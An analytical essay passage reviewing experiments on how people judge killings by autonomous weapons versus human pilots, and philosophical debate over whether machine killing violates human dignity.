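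The story is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. During a war between two countries, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. In one version the pilot is Woods, an experienced human, and in the other it is EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

Participants first rated how morally wrong it was to drop the bomb, from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 7 ("extremely wrong"). The ratings for the human and the AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.207). If the type of pilot made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The effect of the pilot also did not vary significantly between countries.

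Participants also rated moral responsibility from 1 to 7, and here the type of pilot made a clear difference. They held Woods more responsible than EMEX2, and they held the general more responsible if he had sent EMEX2. The table gives the size of both effects in standard deviations.

| Country | How much more responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI than for sending the human |
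|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The AI's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the middle in Japan. Philosophers broadly agree that it makes no sense to hold such a system morally responsible, so this surprised Kneer and Christen. They suggest that people may see the AI as malicious or reckless, or may blame it out of habit without really believing that it has intentions.

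Americans and Germans clearly held the general responsible when he had sent the AI, but not when he had sent Woods. Japanese participants held him responsible either way. Across the three countries, participants considered the general less responsible for sending the AI than Woods for dropping the bomb himself. But the average of the pilot's and the general's ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. So participants placed more of the responsibility on the general and less on the pilot when the pilot was an AI.

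These ratings rule out one dull explanation for the similar wrongness scores. Participants had noticed who was flying the aircraft.

### How much weight the null result can bear

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there isn't one. Bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender is close to the worst thing a pilot can do. If most participants chose 6 or 7 whether a pilot or an AI dropped the bomb, the scale left them little room to rate the bombing as worse when the AI did it.

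The study was also too small to detect a slight difference reliably. With about 150 people per version, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The p-value implies an observed difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. Allowing for chance, the true difference could lie anywhere between a very small difference in the opposite direction and nearly 0.4. Within a single country, with around 50 people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation.

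Even so, a sample this size would almost certainly reveal a gap as large as the one in Bigman and Gray's missile experiments, unless ratings were too close to the top of the scale for it to appear. The null result is therefore good evidence against a very large difference in wrongness but not against a small one.

The bombing was also a war crime, and the people who read about it may have been too appalled by the crime to care much about who committed it. The intuition against machine killing matters most where a human soldier would have been entitled to kill, as with the insurgents in the hut. Kneer and Christen call for tests with other scenarios.

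### A strike that commanders have approved

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, used a case closer to lawful killing, adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike against them, but the missile might also kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or a disembodied AI then either launches the strike or cancels it. Each of the 720 participants read one version and said whether the decision was morally wrong.

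When the human pilot launched the strike, 15% called it wrong, compared with 28% when the drone or the AI launched it. When the strike was cancelled, 26% thought the human was wrong to cancel and 20% thought the machines were. This reversal was statistically significant overall (p = 0.02).

Few people condemned any of these decisions, so there was room for a difference to appear, and participants judged the machine's launch more harshly. But they also judged its restraint more leniently, so they weren't harsher about everything the machine did. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trolley-type dilemma in which people thought it more wrong for a robot to let five people die than to sacrifice one to save them, but thought the opposite for a human.

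Someone with the intuition against machine killing might answer as participants did about the strike, reasoning that if a machine does wrong by deciding to kill, it does better to hold back. But in two further experiments, Malle and colleagues asked participants what the decider should do before telling them what it did. Participants favoured a launch about equally for all three deciders, with averages of 83% for the human and the AI and 80% for the drone.

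The researchers think that people excuse a pilot who carries out an approved strike because he is following orders, and that they see a machine as less bound up in the chain of command. To test this, they had the pilot check with his commanders and receive full authority to decide for himself. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants had blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but they blamed the pilot with full authority only 8.5 points more. This reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

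If it is right, it affects the other experiments too. Colonel Jones has a rank, so readers will assume that he has training and the legal authority to order a strike. CompNet has no rank to suggest either. An experiment can therefore match the deaths exactly and still compare an authorised decider with one whose authority is unclear.

A bigger problem is that Malle and colleagues excluded anyone whose comments denied that the machine could be a moral agent at all, which removed 29% of participants for the AI and 51% for the drone. Someone who writes that a machine has no moral compass may well think it should not decide to kill, so the results may leave out many of the people who have that intuition. The researchers note that most of those they excluded gave the machine little or no blame. But a person can refuse to blame a machine and still be angry that somebody let it decide.

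Peace Research Center Prague reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support for autonomous weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This is some evidence that hatred of the victims is not the only reason people accept the strikes in the many experiments that use terrorists as targets.

### Objecting to the delegation

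These findings fit together if people object mainly to giving the machine the decision. A participant could think that CompNet should never have had control of the missile and still think the children's deaths were just as terrible as if Colonel Jones had fired it. Someone could also think that nobody should have put a machine in charge, but that once it is in charge, it should launch an approved strike.

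Participants gave General Smith extra responsibility for sending EMEX2, which is consistent with this. They may have thought that sending an AI into battle was a wrong in addition to the bombing. Or they may only have doubted that an AI could bear the full responsibility and passed some of it to the nearest human. Asking participants how wrong it was to send the aircraft would have helped to separate these explanations, but Kneer and Christen did not ask this.

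In both missile experiments and the one about a failed surgery, Bigman and Gray also asked for other judgments, including how much compensation the victim's family deserved. They wanted to build a separate study on the answers, but the effects were less clear than they had hoped. This is a weak hint that whether a human or a machine decides affects people's view of who should be in charge more than their view of the harm.

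One objection to delegation is that handing the decision to a machine is wrong even before anyone dies. On this view, a general who sends out an autonomous weapon acts wrongly even if it finds no targets and flies home, much as a drunk driver acts wrongly even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The farmer's family could complain that nobody should have left the decision to a program, without claiming that his death was worse than if a pilot had killed him.

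The *AI in the Sky* results fit less well, because participants called the machine's launch wrong more often than the human's. They may have been condemning the delegation, since the researchers asked only whether the decision was morally wrong and gave them no separate way to object to delegating it. Or people may really think a killing is slightly worse when a machine carries it out, in which case Kneer and Christen's story was too extreme, or their sample too small, to show it.

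### Do participants believe that the outcomes are equal?

Telling participants how one strike ended does not determine what they expect from the next. Bigman and Gray asked who should make "these decisions", in the plural. A participant might reasonably think that CompNet was lucky to hit the terrorist. Another might think that the deaths of four children revealed a flaw that the program would repeat, whereas the colonel had made a mistake and would learn from it. The comprehension questions covered who had made the decision and how the strike had ended, but a participant could answer both correctly and still expect the machine to do worse in future.

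In one condition, *Algorithmic Aversion?* told people that both weapons carry the same risk. People who believe this would expect the risk to be the same in future strikes too.

A higher success rate does not always make a machine's decision more acceptable to people. In another of Bigman and Gray's experiments, 482 people read that doctors' decisions about the risky surgery turn out well 75% of the time on average. Each then rated how permissible it was for either a doctor or a computer, with a success rate of 75% or 95%, to make the decision. The higher rate made no significant difference to the ratings for either. A computer that succeeded 95% of the time scored 2.63, slightly lower than the 2.94 for a doctor who succeeded 75% of the time, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.067).

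Participants may not have believed the 95% figure, or may have believed it but thought it irrelevant to who should decide. Distrust of computers cannot be the whole explanation, because a better record did not help the doctor either.

A researcher could ask participants how many civilians they expect a human and a machine to each kill in the next hundred strikes, and then look only at those who give the same number for both. These participants probably liked machines more to begin with, so the study would underestimate how much aversion to machines remains in the population as a whole when people expect equal deaths.

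### Judging one strike or comparing two

In most of these experiments, each participant read about only one decider, so it is hard to know whether the two groups used the scale in the same way. One participant may rate CompNet against other computers, while another rates the colonel against other officers.

Success rates can matter much more when people compare a human with a machine than when they judge one alone. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose whether a doctor or a computer should make a decision about surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. The same rates had made no significant difference to people who rated only a doctor or only a computer.

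A forced choice between an equally good doctor and computer doesn't show how strongly people prefer one over the other. The 93% who chose the doctor would have done so whether they slightly preferred the doctor or found the computer abhorrent. Most of them switched when the computer was better, which suggests that extra successful operations could outweigh their preference. The 28% who stayed with the doctor may have objected more strongly, or they may not have believed the figures. People might also be less willing to switch if the machine were deciding whom to kill rather than whether to operate.

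People's preferences also depend on the options they are given. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a choice between a doctor, a computer, and a doctor advised by the computer, 64 chose the advised doctor, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. Most people accepted a role for the computer as long as a human made the final decision.

Comparison also has a drawback, because it shows participants what the researcher is testing. A man who would recoil from a news report about the program's strike on the hut might rate both strikes the same once he sees that the same six people die. If he had assumed the program killed more farmers, the comparison has corrected a mistake. But if he thinks a program should not choose who dies, he may have given equal ratings only because he could not defend a difference. Kneer and Christen favour repeating their experiment with each participant judging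 both pilots, since such designs tend to reduce bias.

The better method depends on whose reaction one wants to predict. A defence ministry buying drones will compare the two kinds directly, but the farmer's neighbours will hear about only one strike.

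## How much of the aversion is an expectation of error?

A ministry comparing piloted and autonomous drones will ask which makes fewer mistakes, and most of the public cares about that too. A majority of Americans choose a program over a pilot when they read that the program misidentifies fewer civilians. But a large majority choose the pilot when they read that the two are equally accurate, so an expectation of error probably doesn't fully explain the aversion.

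### Opposition to a useful weapon

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that Americans object less to autonomous weapons when the weapons are more useful than the alternatives. When he asked a question much like Carpenter's, with no context, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. He gave other respondents context as well. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than other weapons, and some that they were no more effective.

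None of Horowitz's scenarios made autonomous weapons worse than the alternatives. He later explained that Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and that he wanted to know how much of this opposition would remain if people heard good things about the weapons.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had primed people to think only about usefulness. In Duck of Minerva, she listed worries from her own respondents that he could have tested instead: civilian deaths, robots going haywire, and a slide towards more frequent war. She compared his method to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is ticking and that torture works. More people will then approve of torture, but this shows when they will override their conscience, not that they have no moral objection. Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opinion depends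 on context.

He is right about that narrower claim, and Carpenter agreed with it. But his scenarios cannot show how much of the opposition comes from an expectation of error, because they described what the weapons would do for American troops and missions and left out civilians. Evidence that a program is very good at destroying a hut would not reassure someone who fears it will also kill the farmer beside it.

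### A choice between two drones

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka varied the risk to civilians directly. They recruited 999 Americans through the survey platform Prolific in June 2022. Everyone read about a commander in Nigeria choosing between two drones, either of which would keep UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. The control group read nothing more. The other four read about data from previous operations on how often each kind of drone misidentified civilians. Two of these groups read that the risk was equal, and one of the two also read about the officers who would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. The "unequal risk" group read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to misidentify civilians, and the "highly unequal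 risk" group read that it was much more likely to.

The researchers kept the stated risks low because people might reject any strike that was very likely to kill civilians. They drew partly on figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed by American drones are civilians.

Finally, participants said which drone the commander should use. They could answer "neither", but then they had to pick one of the two anyway.

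| Group | Chose the autonomous drone | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 of 216 (7%) | |
| Equal risk | 28 of 202 (14%) | 2.011 times the control group's (p = 0.034) |
| Equal risk, with accountable officers | 31 of 189 (16%) | 1.219 times the equal-risk group's (p = 0.484) |
| Unequal risk | 117 of 188 (62%) | 10.24 times the equal-risk group's (p < 0.001) |
| Highly unequal risk | 137 of 204 (67%) | 1.241 times the unequal-risk group's (p = 0.308) |

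The paper reports odds ratios, so the counts in the table were calculated from those ratios and the group sizes. Only one set of whole numbers fits. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the other one. In the control group they were 16 to 200, or 0.08. Multiplying by 2.011 gives 0.161, which is 28 people to 174. Multiplying that by 10.24 gives 1.65, or 117 to 71. In this last step the odds rose about tenfold, but the share of people who chose the autonomous drone rose only about four and a half times, from 14% to 62%.

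The 7% in the control group is far lower than the support found in polls. In Horowitz's survey, 38% of respondents who were given no context supported autonomous weapons. But poll respondents say whether they favour the weapons at all, while participants in this experiment could choose a remote-controlled drone that could do the same job. Many people who support autonomous weapons in polls may accept them without preferring them to a human pilot.

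### Removing the aversion and outweighing it

The jump from 14% to 62% is the most striking result, and the researchers conclude that public attitudes are "significantly contingent" on how error-prone the weapons are compared with human-operated ones. That is true, but the people who switched may still think a human should decide and care more about saving the extra lives.

The equal-risk group is the only one in which the supposed difference in accuracy disappears and nothing replaces it. If people had preferred the pilot only because they expected him to make fewer mistakes, about half of this group should have chosen each drone. Instead, the pilot's share fell only from 93% to 86%.

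Even this small fall is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who could not recall the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the American population. Among the participants, 63% had a degree, compared with 48% of the population.

The researchers say that the experiment does not prove that fear of accidents is the only or main cause of the aversion. Taken at face value, the figures seem to support the stronger claim that an expectation of error explains a minor part of people's preference for the pilot, but that a real difference in accuracy overrides that preference in most people.

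The main reason not to take these results at face value is that people may have doubted that the risks were equal. If they did, the expectation of error accounts for more of the aversion than the results suggest.

### What people expect without being told

The researchers partly addressed that worry in a separate survey. They gave the control group's scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and about 37% for the remote-controlled one. So people expect the program to make more mistakes than the pilot, though they expect the pilot to make many too.

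The 300 people then chose between a drone controlled by the program and one controlled by the pilot. Those who thought the program relatively safer were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the two risks were roughly equal still tended to choose the pilot. Nobody had told them that the risks were equal, so disbelief in such a claim cannot explain their choice.

The odds ratio was 1.036, apparently for each percentage point of difference in the estimates, which compounds to about 1.9 over the average gap of 18 points. Someone who expects equal risks should therefore have nearly twice the odds of choosing the autonomous drone as someone who expects the average gap. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.011. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that their results are similar.

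Neither answer is exact. People may give the autonomous drone a high risk of error because they already find it repugnant, which would make expected error look more important than it is. But a number that someone makes up for a survey is a poor measure of what she believes, and poor measures tend to make a relationship look weaker than it is.

The survey also asked about only one kind of error. A participant might think the two drones are equally likely to mistake a farmer for an insurgent but worry that hackers could take over the autonomous one, or that it could fly off and attack another village. Her preference for the pilot would still come from a fear of bad outcomes, and better technology could remove it.

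Error seems more important when judged by people's explanations than by their choices. Most people in the control group who chose the pilot wrote about accuracy or unreliable technology. One thought that "a real person could probably better identify innocent civilians". Others objected on principle, including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". A third kind of answer combined the two. One participant expected the autonomous drone to kill more innocent people because a human "can make the moral choice not to fire". This participant expected more mistakes because the machine lacks a conscience, so classifying the comment as only about error or only about morality would leave out half of its meaning.

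### The point at which half would switch

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much more accurate the machine must be before half the participants would choose it. A simple model is

log-odds of choosing the autonomous drone = *a* + *b* × (human risk − machine risk).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when people split evenly and negative when most choose the pilot. The number *a* measures the preference at equal risk, when the second term is zero, and *b* measures how strongly people respond to a difference in risk.

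At equal risk the odds were 28 to 174, so *a* is the logarithm of 0.161, or about −1.83. The difference in risk in the "unequal risk" condition counts as one unit. It multiplied the odds by 10.24, so *b* is the logarithm of 10.24, or about 2.33. The two terms cancel out at 1.83 ÷ 2.33, or about 0.8 units, so people would split evenly if the machine had about four-fifths of the modest advantage that the "unequal risk" group read about.

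This is one way to measure the strength of the preference for a human decider. In this model, an average participant would accept a somewhat higher risk to civilians to keep the pilot, but not one as high as in the "unequal risk" condition. With groups of this size, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9.

The model's assumption of a straight line matters more than chance does, because the line passes through only two points and people may not respond linearly. Many might switch as soon as the machine has any advantage, because they treat accuracy as the tie-breaker. The break-even point would then be much closer to zero. The "highly unequal risk" group gives some reason to think so, because the response had already flattened out by that point.

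### The third who keep the pilot

Making the autonomous drone's advantage much larger raised the share of participants who chose it only from 62% to 67%, and the difference was not significant. Even then, a third of the participants chose the pilot, although they had read that he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. If the straight line had continued, an advantage twice as large as the first would have raised the drone's share to about 94%.

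One would expect this plateau if some people would object however accurate the machine was. They might believe that a machine must never decide to kill, or that it may do so only to prevent a catastrophe. Once everyone who could be persuaded by accuracy had been won over, further improvements would have no effect. Horowitz and Maxey would expect the same split between people who care about outcomes and people who object to the weapon itself.

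There are more mundane explanations, though. Some of the third may not have believed the figures, or may have thought that data from previous operations were a poor guide to this village. Others may not have read the figures carefully, since the main analysis kept people who failed the question about the stated risk. People who would have preferred neither drone had to choose one, so their choice may reveal little about their view of machines. The plateau itself is also uncertain, because with groups of this size the true change could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 14.

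A participant could also accept the accuracy figures for this strike and still prefer the pilot for a practical reason, such as a belief that a country that starts using autonomous drones will go to war more often.

Many of the other two-thirds, who switch to the autonomous drone when it is safer, must prefer the pilot at equal risk or else doubt that the risks are really equal. If they cared only about accuracy and believed the risks were equal, they would have split about evenly between the two drones. At least 34% or so of all participants would then have chosen the autonomous drone, even if the remaining third all chose the pilot, but only 14% did.

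It would help to know whether the third who kept the pilot would do so however high the pilot's risk was. A researcher could keep raising that risk until almost nobody chose the pilot, and then ask the few who still did whether they believed the figures. Like Horowitz's experiment, this one also had no condition in which the program was less accurate than the pilot. Very few people chose the program even without any information, so very few would probably choose it in that condition.

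People may feel a similar remaining aversion to weapons without any autonomy. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin in which Americans judged strikes that varied in expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon. People preferred strikes with fewer casualties even when these were less likely to succeed. But the type of weapon still mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same. If people can object to one weapon more than another when expected casualties are equal, some of the remaining aversion in the drone experiment could be an ordinary dislike of an unfamiliar weapon.

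### Accountability and dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?* also tested two explanations other than an expectation of error. The first was that people worry no one will be held responsible for a wrongful death. Telling participants that officers would be accountable raised the share who chose the autonomous drone only from 14% to 16%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger survey of 1,037 Americans repeated the comparison and also found no significant effect. In the control group of the main experiment, only 8 of the 216 participants mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

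Yet people do see a difference when asked. In the larger survey, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. But people who held these beliefs were about as likely to prefer the piloted drone as those who saw no difference.

The result is weaker evidence against the responsibility explanation than it looks. Reading about the officers did not significantly change people's views on whether accountability would be harder, so the result can't show what would happen if that worry went away. Better evidence is that people's beliefs about accountability did not predict their choice, since this doesn't depend on whether the reading changed those beliefs.

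To test the dignity explanation, the researchers went back to the same 999 participants a month later, and 836 of them rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 6. The first was that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity", and the second that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". The third was that a proposed machine for carrying out prison executions without human control would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three ratings to get each participant's "human dignity concern".

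People with greater concern about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. Overall, this relationship was significant with and without controls for age, politics and attitudes to robots, but not when the researchers weighted the sample. It also depended on the risk that people had read about, and was not significant in either group in which the autonomous drone was safer. The researchers conclude that people are willing to set their concerns about dignity aside for even a modest gain in accuracy.

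It is doubtful that the measure captures dignity at all. A person who agrees that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans has more or less stated the intuition against machine killing, whatever the reason for it, so agreement should predict a preference for the pilot. The link with people's choices may therefore show only that the intuition is consistent over a month, not that it comes from concern for the victim's dignity.

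The larger survey supports this doubt. When the researchers asked directly, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a pilot and being killed by a computer program. But 41% thought it was less ethical for the program to kill, and people who thought so were more likely to choose the pilot. In their written explanations, no participants in the main experiment used the word "dignity" or complained that a machine treats people as objects.

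The researchers also tested eight differences between the drones together, using about 160 people from the control condition who had rated the drones before choosing. Three predicted the choice: which drone was less likely to hit civilians by mistake, which was more likely to accomplish the mission, and which killed more ethically. Cost, accountability, moral responsibility, dignity and whether the weapon would make leaders readier to use force did not. With so few people, the analysis could easily have missed a weak effect. But it does suggest that people care about ethics as well as accuracy, since two people who expected the same number of mistakes still tended to choose differently if one thought killing by program was less ethical than the other did.

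It is unclear what these people meant by "less ethical". They might have meant that the program has no compassion, as some participants wrote, or they might have been restating their preference for the pilot in moral language.

### Other countries and other machines

All the figures so far come from Americans. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the work in the United States and extended it to Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague, where several of them work, they planned the analysis in advance and found that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of misidentifying targets. The sensitivity to accuracy is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Americans, though Chinese respondents were more favourable overall.

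The preference for humans also extends well beyond weapons. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm's decision in favour of a human's even though the algorithm performs better. Studies that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite found that this aversion depends on the type and complexity of the task and on whether people have seen the algorithm make a mistake. People forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Patients who prefer a doctor's diagnosis to a computer's tend to believe that the computer cannot take account of what is unique about them.

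That last reason also applies to weapons. A farmer carrying a long tool might hope that a pilot would look twice, whereas a program might match him to a category and fire. The greater tolerance for human error could matter too. Participants in the drone experiment read only a summary of past performance, but news footage of a village that an autonomous drone had destroyed by mistake might turn people against such drones even if pilots had destroyed more villages.

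Woods (2022) argues that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines on the roads, in courts, in hospitals and in the military, and that this bias harms them. The drone experiment supports him only in part. Most participants chose the machine when they had read that it was more accurate. Only about a third chose the pilot after reading that the pilot was more likely to kill civilians, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The 86% who chose the pilot when the risks were equal were not accepting a greater risk to civilians, at least if they believed the figures.

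Calling the preference algorithm aversion also doesn't explain it. The label covers both a patient who thinks a computer will overlook her symptoms and a voter who thinks a computer should not decide who dies. Better evidence about the computer's performance might change the patient's mind. Woods is right that choosing the worse decider is a mistake if only the number of deaths matters. The participants who kept the less accurate pilot may have been making that mistake, or they may have thought that a person is owed more than a low risk of error.

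## Does being killed by a machine violate human dignity?

Philosophers and campaigners who think that accuracy is not enough often say that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. This can mean at least three things: that a program treats its victim as an object, that it cannot understand what a death means, or that it takes away the victim's last chance of mercy. These complaints have different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

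Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the philosopher Peter Asaro are two of the best-known defenders of the dignity argument. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) explains that both would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons followed the laws of war as well as soldiers do.

Dignity here means the worth that every human being has by being human. In everyday use, the word can also mean the self-respect and standing that humiliation can damage, which causes confusion. People say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that the prisoners had a dignity nobody could take away. Sharkey notes that these statements can both be true, because they refer to different kinds of dignity. Violating someone's inherent dignity means treating them as if they lacked that worth, even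 though they still have it.

### The victim as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn wrote that anyone who programs a robot to kill people treats a rational being as "merely an object". Heyns called such a killing "death by algorithm" and compared its victims to pests or unwanted objects. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes both on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

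The argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity starts from Kant's idea that rational beings have a worth with no equivalent, so nobody may treat them merely as objects. The second premise is that a targeting program responds to a person as it would to a truck, by matching measurements to a category. The conclusion is that anyone who lets such a program choose whom to kill treats the victim merely as an object.

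The second premise is the weaker one. A program can't despise anyone, so any disrespect for the people in the hut must come from the commander who sends the drone. But he may have chosen the autonomous drone because it was less likely to kill the farmer, and that wouldn't suggest contempt.

The dignity argument also has difficulty separating autonomous weapons from older ones. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asks whether the infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous machine guns would. Discussing Kant, Pop similarly argues that if dignity comes from our capacity to govern ourselves, every weapon that kills us against our will attacks it, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

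A defender could reply that the machine gun has a gunner, while an autonomous weapon picks its own victims. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, answers that there are two decisions. The person who programs the weapon to attack enemy combatants makes the "macro-choice", and the machine makes only the "micro-choice" of which combatant to attack. He compares this to a soldier who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell may kill one man and miss the next, and often the only explanation is that the dead man was a combatant in the wrong place. If that death doesn't violate his dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why the machine's micro-choice should.

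If being sorted by a program is worse than being hit by a stray shell, as someone might still feel, then picking among the insurgents at random would be more respectful than picking carefully, which seems odd.

Zając (2020) argues in *No Right To Mercy* that soldiers attack their enemies as threats, not as objects. Someone who shoots an attacker need not think the attacker's life is worthless. The laws of war also protect enemies as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, a protection nobody gives to vermin. A machine that obeyed those laws would have to spare such enemies too.

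That is a good answer for a soldier who is shooting back. It is less convincing for five men asleep in a hut, and it doesn't apply to the farmer at all. But the pilot also attacks sleeping men and kills the farmer, so this problem isn't specific to the machine either.

### Is dignity too vague?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has been the main critic of these arguments. Sharkey and Zając report that he objects to three "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity": applying it to the human species instead of to individuals, stretching it to cover everything immoral, and using it to express disgust as though that were an argument. In his view, human dignity implies a short list of basic rights, including the right to a minimum of freedom, to relief from suffering, and not to be severely humiliated or treated merely as a means to other people's ends.

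Birnbacher thinks autonomous weapons could violate some of these rights. Civilians living under unpredictable machines might suffer dread so intense that it violates their dignity, much as torture does. But a remote-controlled drone could cause the same suffering. He largely sets soldiers aside, because they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. Zając disagrees, because an army that may lawfully kill enemy soldiers can still wrong them by killing them treacherously or with needless pain.

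Pop considers another meaning of dignity, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron traces to noble rank. Waldron argues that modern societies try to give everyone the respect once reserved for nobles. Being killed by a mere machine might then be an insult, like a duke being struck by a servant. Pop objects that death from a virus would then violate dignity too. A defender could reply that, unlike an ordinary virus, a drone is sent by someone. But soldiers have also sent dogs to attack people, and that seems wrong more because of the terror and pain than because of the dog's low rank.

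Sharkey wants a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they violate human dignity. But she concludes that other weapons violate it too, and that a ban should not depend on dignity because people disagree too much about what it means. She finds it more convincing to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and lack the understanding needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

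The argument shouldn't fail just because "dignity" is vague. "Cruelty" is vague too, but people can still recognise clear cases. A more serious problem is that saying machine killing "violates dignity" often repeats the judgment that it is wrong without giving a reason. Zając therefore asks defenders to say who is wronged and how. The other two arguments come closer to explaining this.

### A machine cannot understand a death

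Asaro thinks that taking a human life requires an informed and considered human judgment. Saxon (2016) explains the reasoning in a doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. On this view, people deserve respect before anyone takes away their rights, and because death is irrevocable, they deserve a valid reason for it. Asaro argues that an algorithm's calculation cannot replace human review, partly because algorithms, unlike people, cannot develop new moral values.

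He also makes the legal argument that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpreting. For example, Red Cross guidelines say that a civilian becomes a lawful target only if his actions do enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Such guidelines are hard to turn into unambiguous instructions for a computer.

That second argument is about error. Zając points out that a process that reliably reached the right legal verdicts would have to respond to the legally relevant facts, so it could not be arbitrary. But a process can respond to the right facts without understanding why they matter, just as a smoke alarm can detect fires reliably without knowing that people can burn. If Asaro means that a killer must understand what it is doing, greater accuracy doesn't answer his objection.

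Saxon objects that the laws of war have never required anyone to give the victim a reason. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers without explanation, and civilians who die in a lawful attack rarely learn why it happened. But this objection doesn't apply to the best version of Asaro's argument, which requires someone to have a good reason for a death, even if the victim never hears it.

Saxon also thinks dignity often has more to do with how people live than with how they die. He cites survivors who told the journalist Vasily Grossman that living in Treblinka was far more terrible than dying there. He argues that what matters is how others treat us and why, not who or what does it. But a machine may have no reasons of its own, so his argument doesn't settle whether being killed by one violates dignity.

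The theologian Bernhard Koch asks for less than Asaro does. In *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, published in Ethik und Militär, he argues that a killer should at least be aware of killing a human being. To a machine without consciousness, he writes, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones. He doesn't object in general to machines acting on human bodies, and he expects that most people would choose a robot to remove their appendix if robots had clearly better results. But killing is final and, unlike an operation, is not done for the good of the person it is done to.

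Koch admits that his argument rests on an intuition and is probably weak. He also notes that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in agony, so a more precise autonomous weapon that killed at once might violate dignity less.

Human killers often fail to meet these standards too. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO's air war over Kosovo, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life when they bombed the coordinates they had received. Zając adds that nobody can inspect a soldier's thoughts, and that people have a right to be treated, but not thought of, in a certain way.

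A defender might answer that the pilots, unlike a machine, *could* have thought about the people below. But it is unclear why a capacity that a pilot doesn't use should matter to the person he kills. One possible reason is that he might have used it and decided not to drop the bomb.

Another version of the argument is about the dignity of the people on the side that uses the machine. Saxon thinks that people who delegate complex moral decisions to machines damage their own dignity, because they give up the chance to reason and develop their own judgment. Heyns makes a similar claim about the people in whose name a machine kills. This fits the "human nationalism" that Carpenter found among Americans, the feeling that humans should do certain things themselves. But the argument doesn't explain what is worse for the farmer. It also depends on how much people delegate, since a general who sends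 one autonomous drone still has plenty of moral decisions to make.

### The loss of any chance of mercy

Leveringhaus's Argument from Human Agency is that sending an autonomous weapon removes the chance for a human to change his mind at the last moment. A soldier with orders to kill can refuse, and soldiers have often declined to engage an enemy, but an autonomous weapon will attack once it has picked a target. Leveringhaus argues that this is a loss because even a permissible killing can be undesirable. For example, pity can be a good reason to spare an enemy soldier even if he has no right to be spared.

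Saxon describes one such case, at Fredericksburg in December 1862. Confederate troops beat back a Union attack but did not counter-attack the weakened Union divisions. One of their officers later explained that they did not want more bloodshed.

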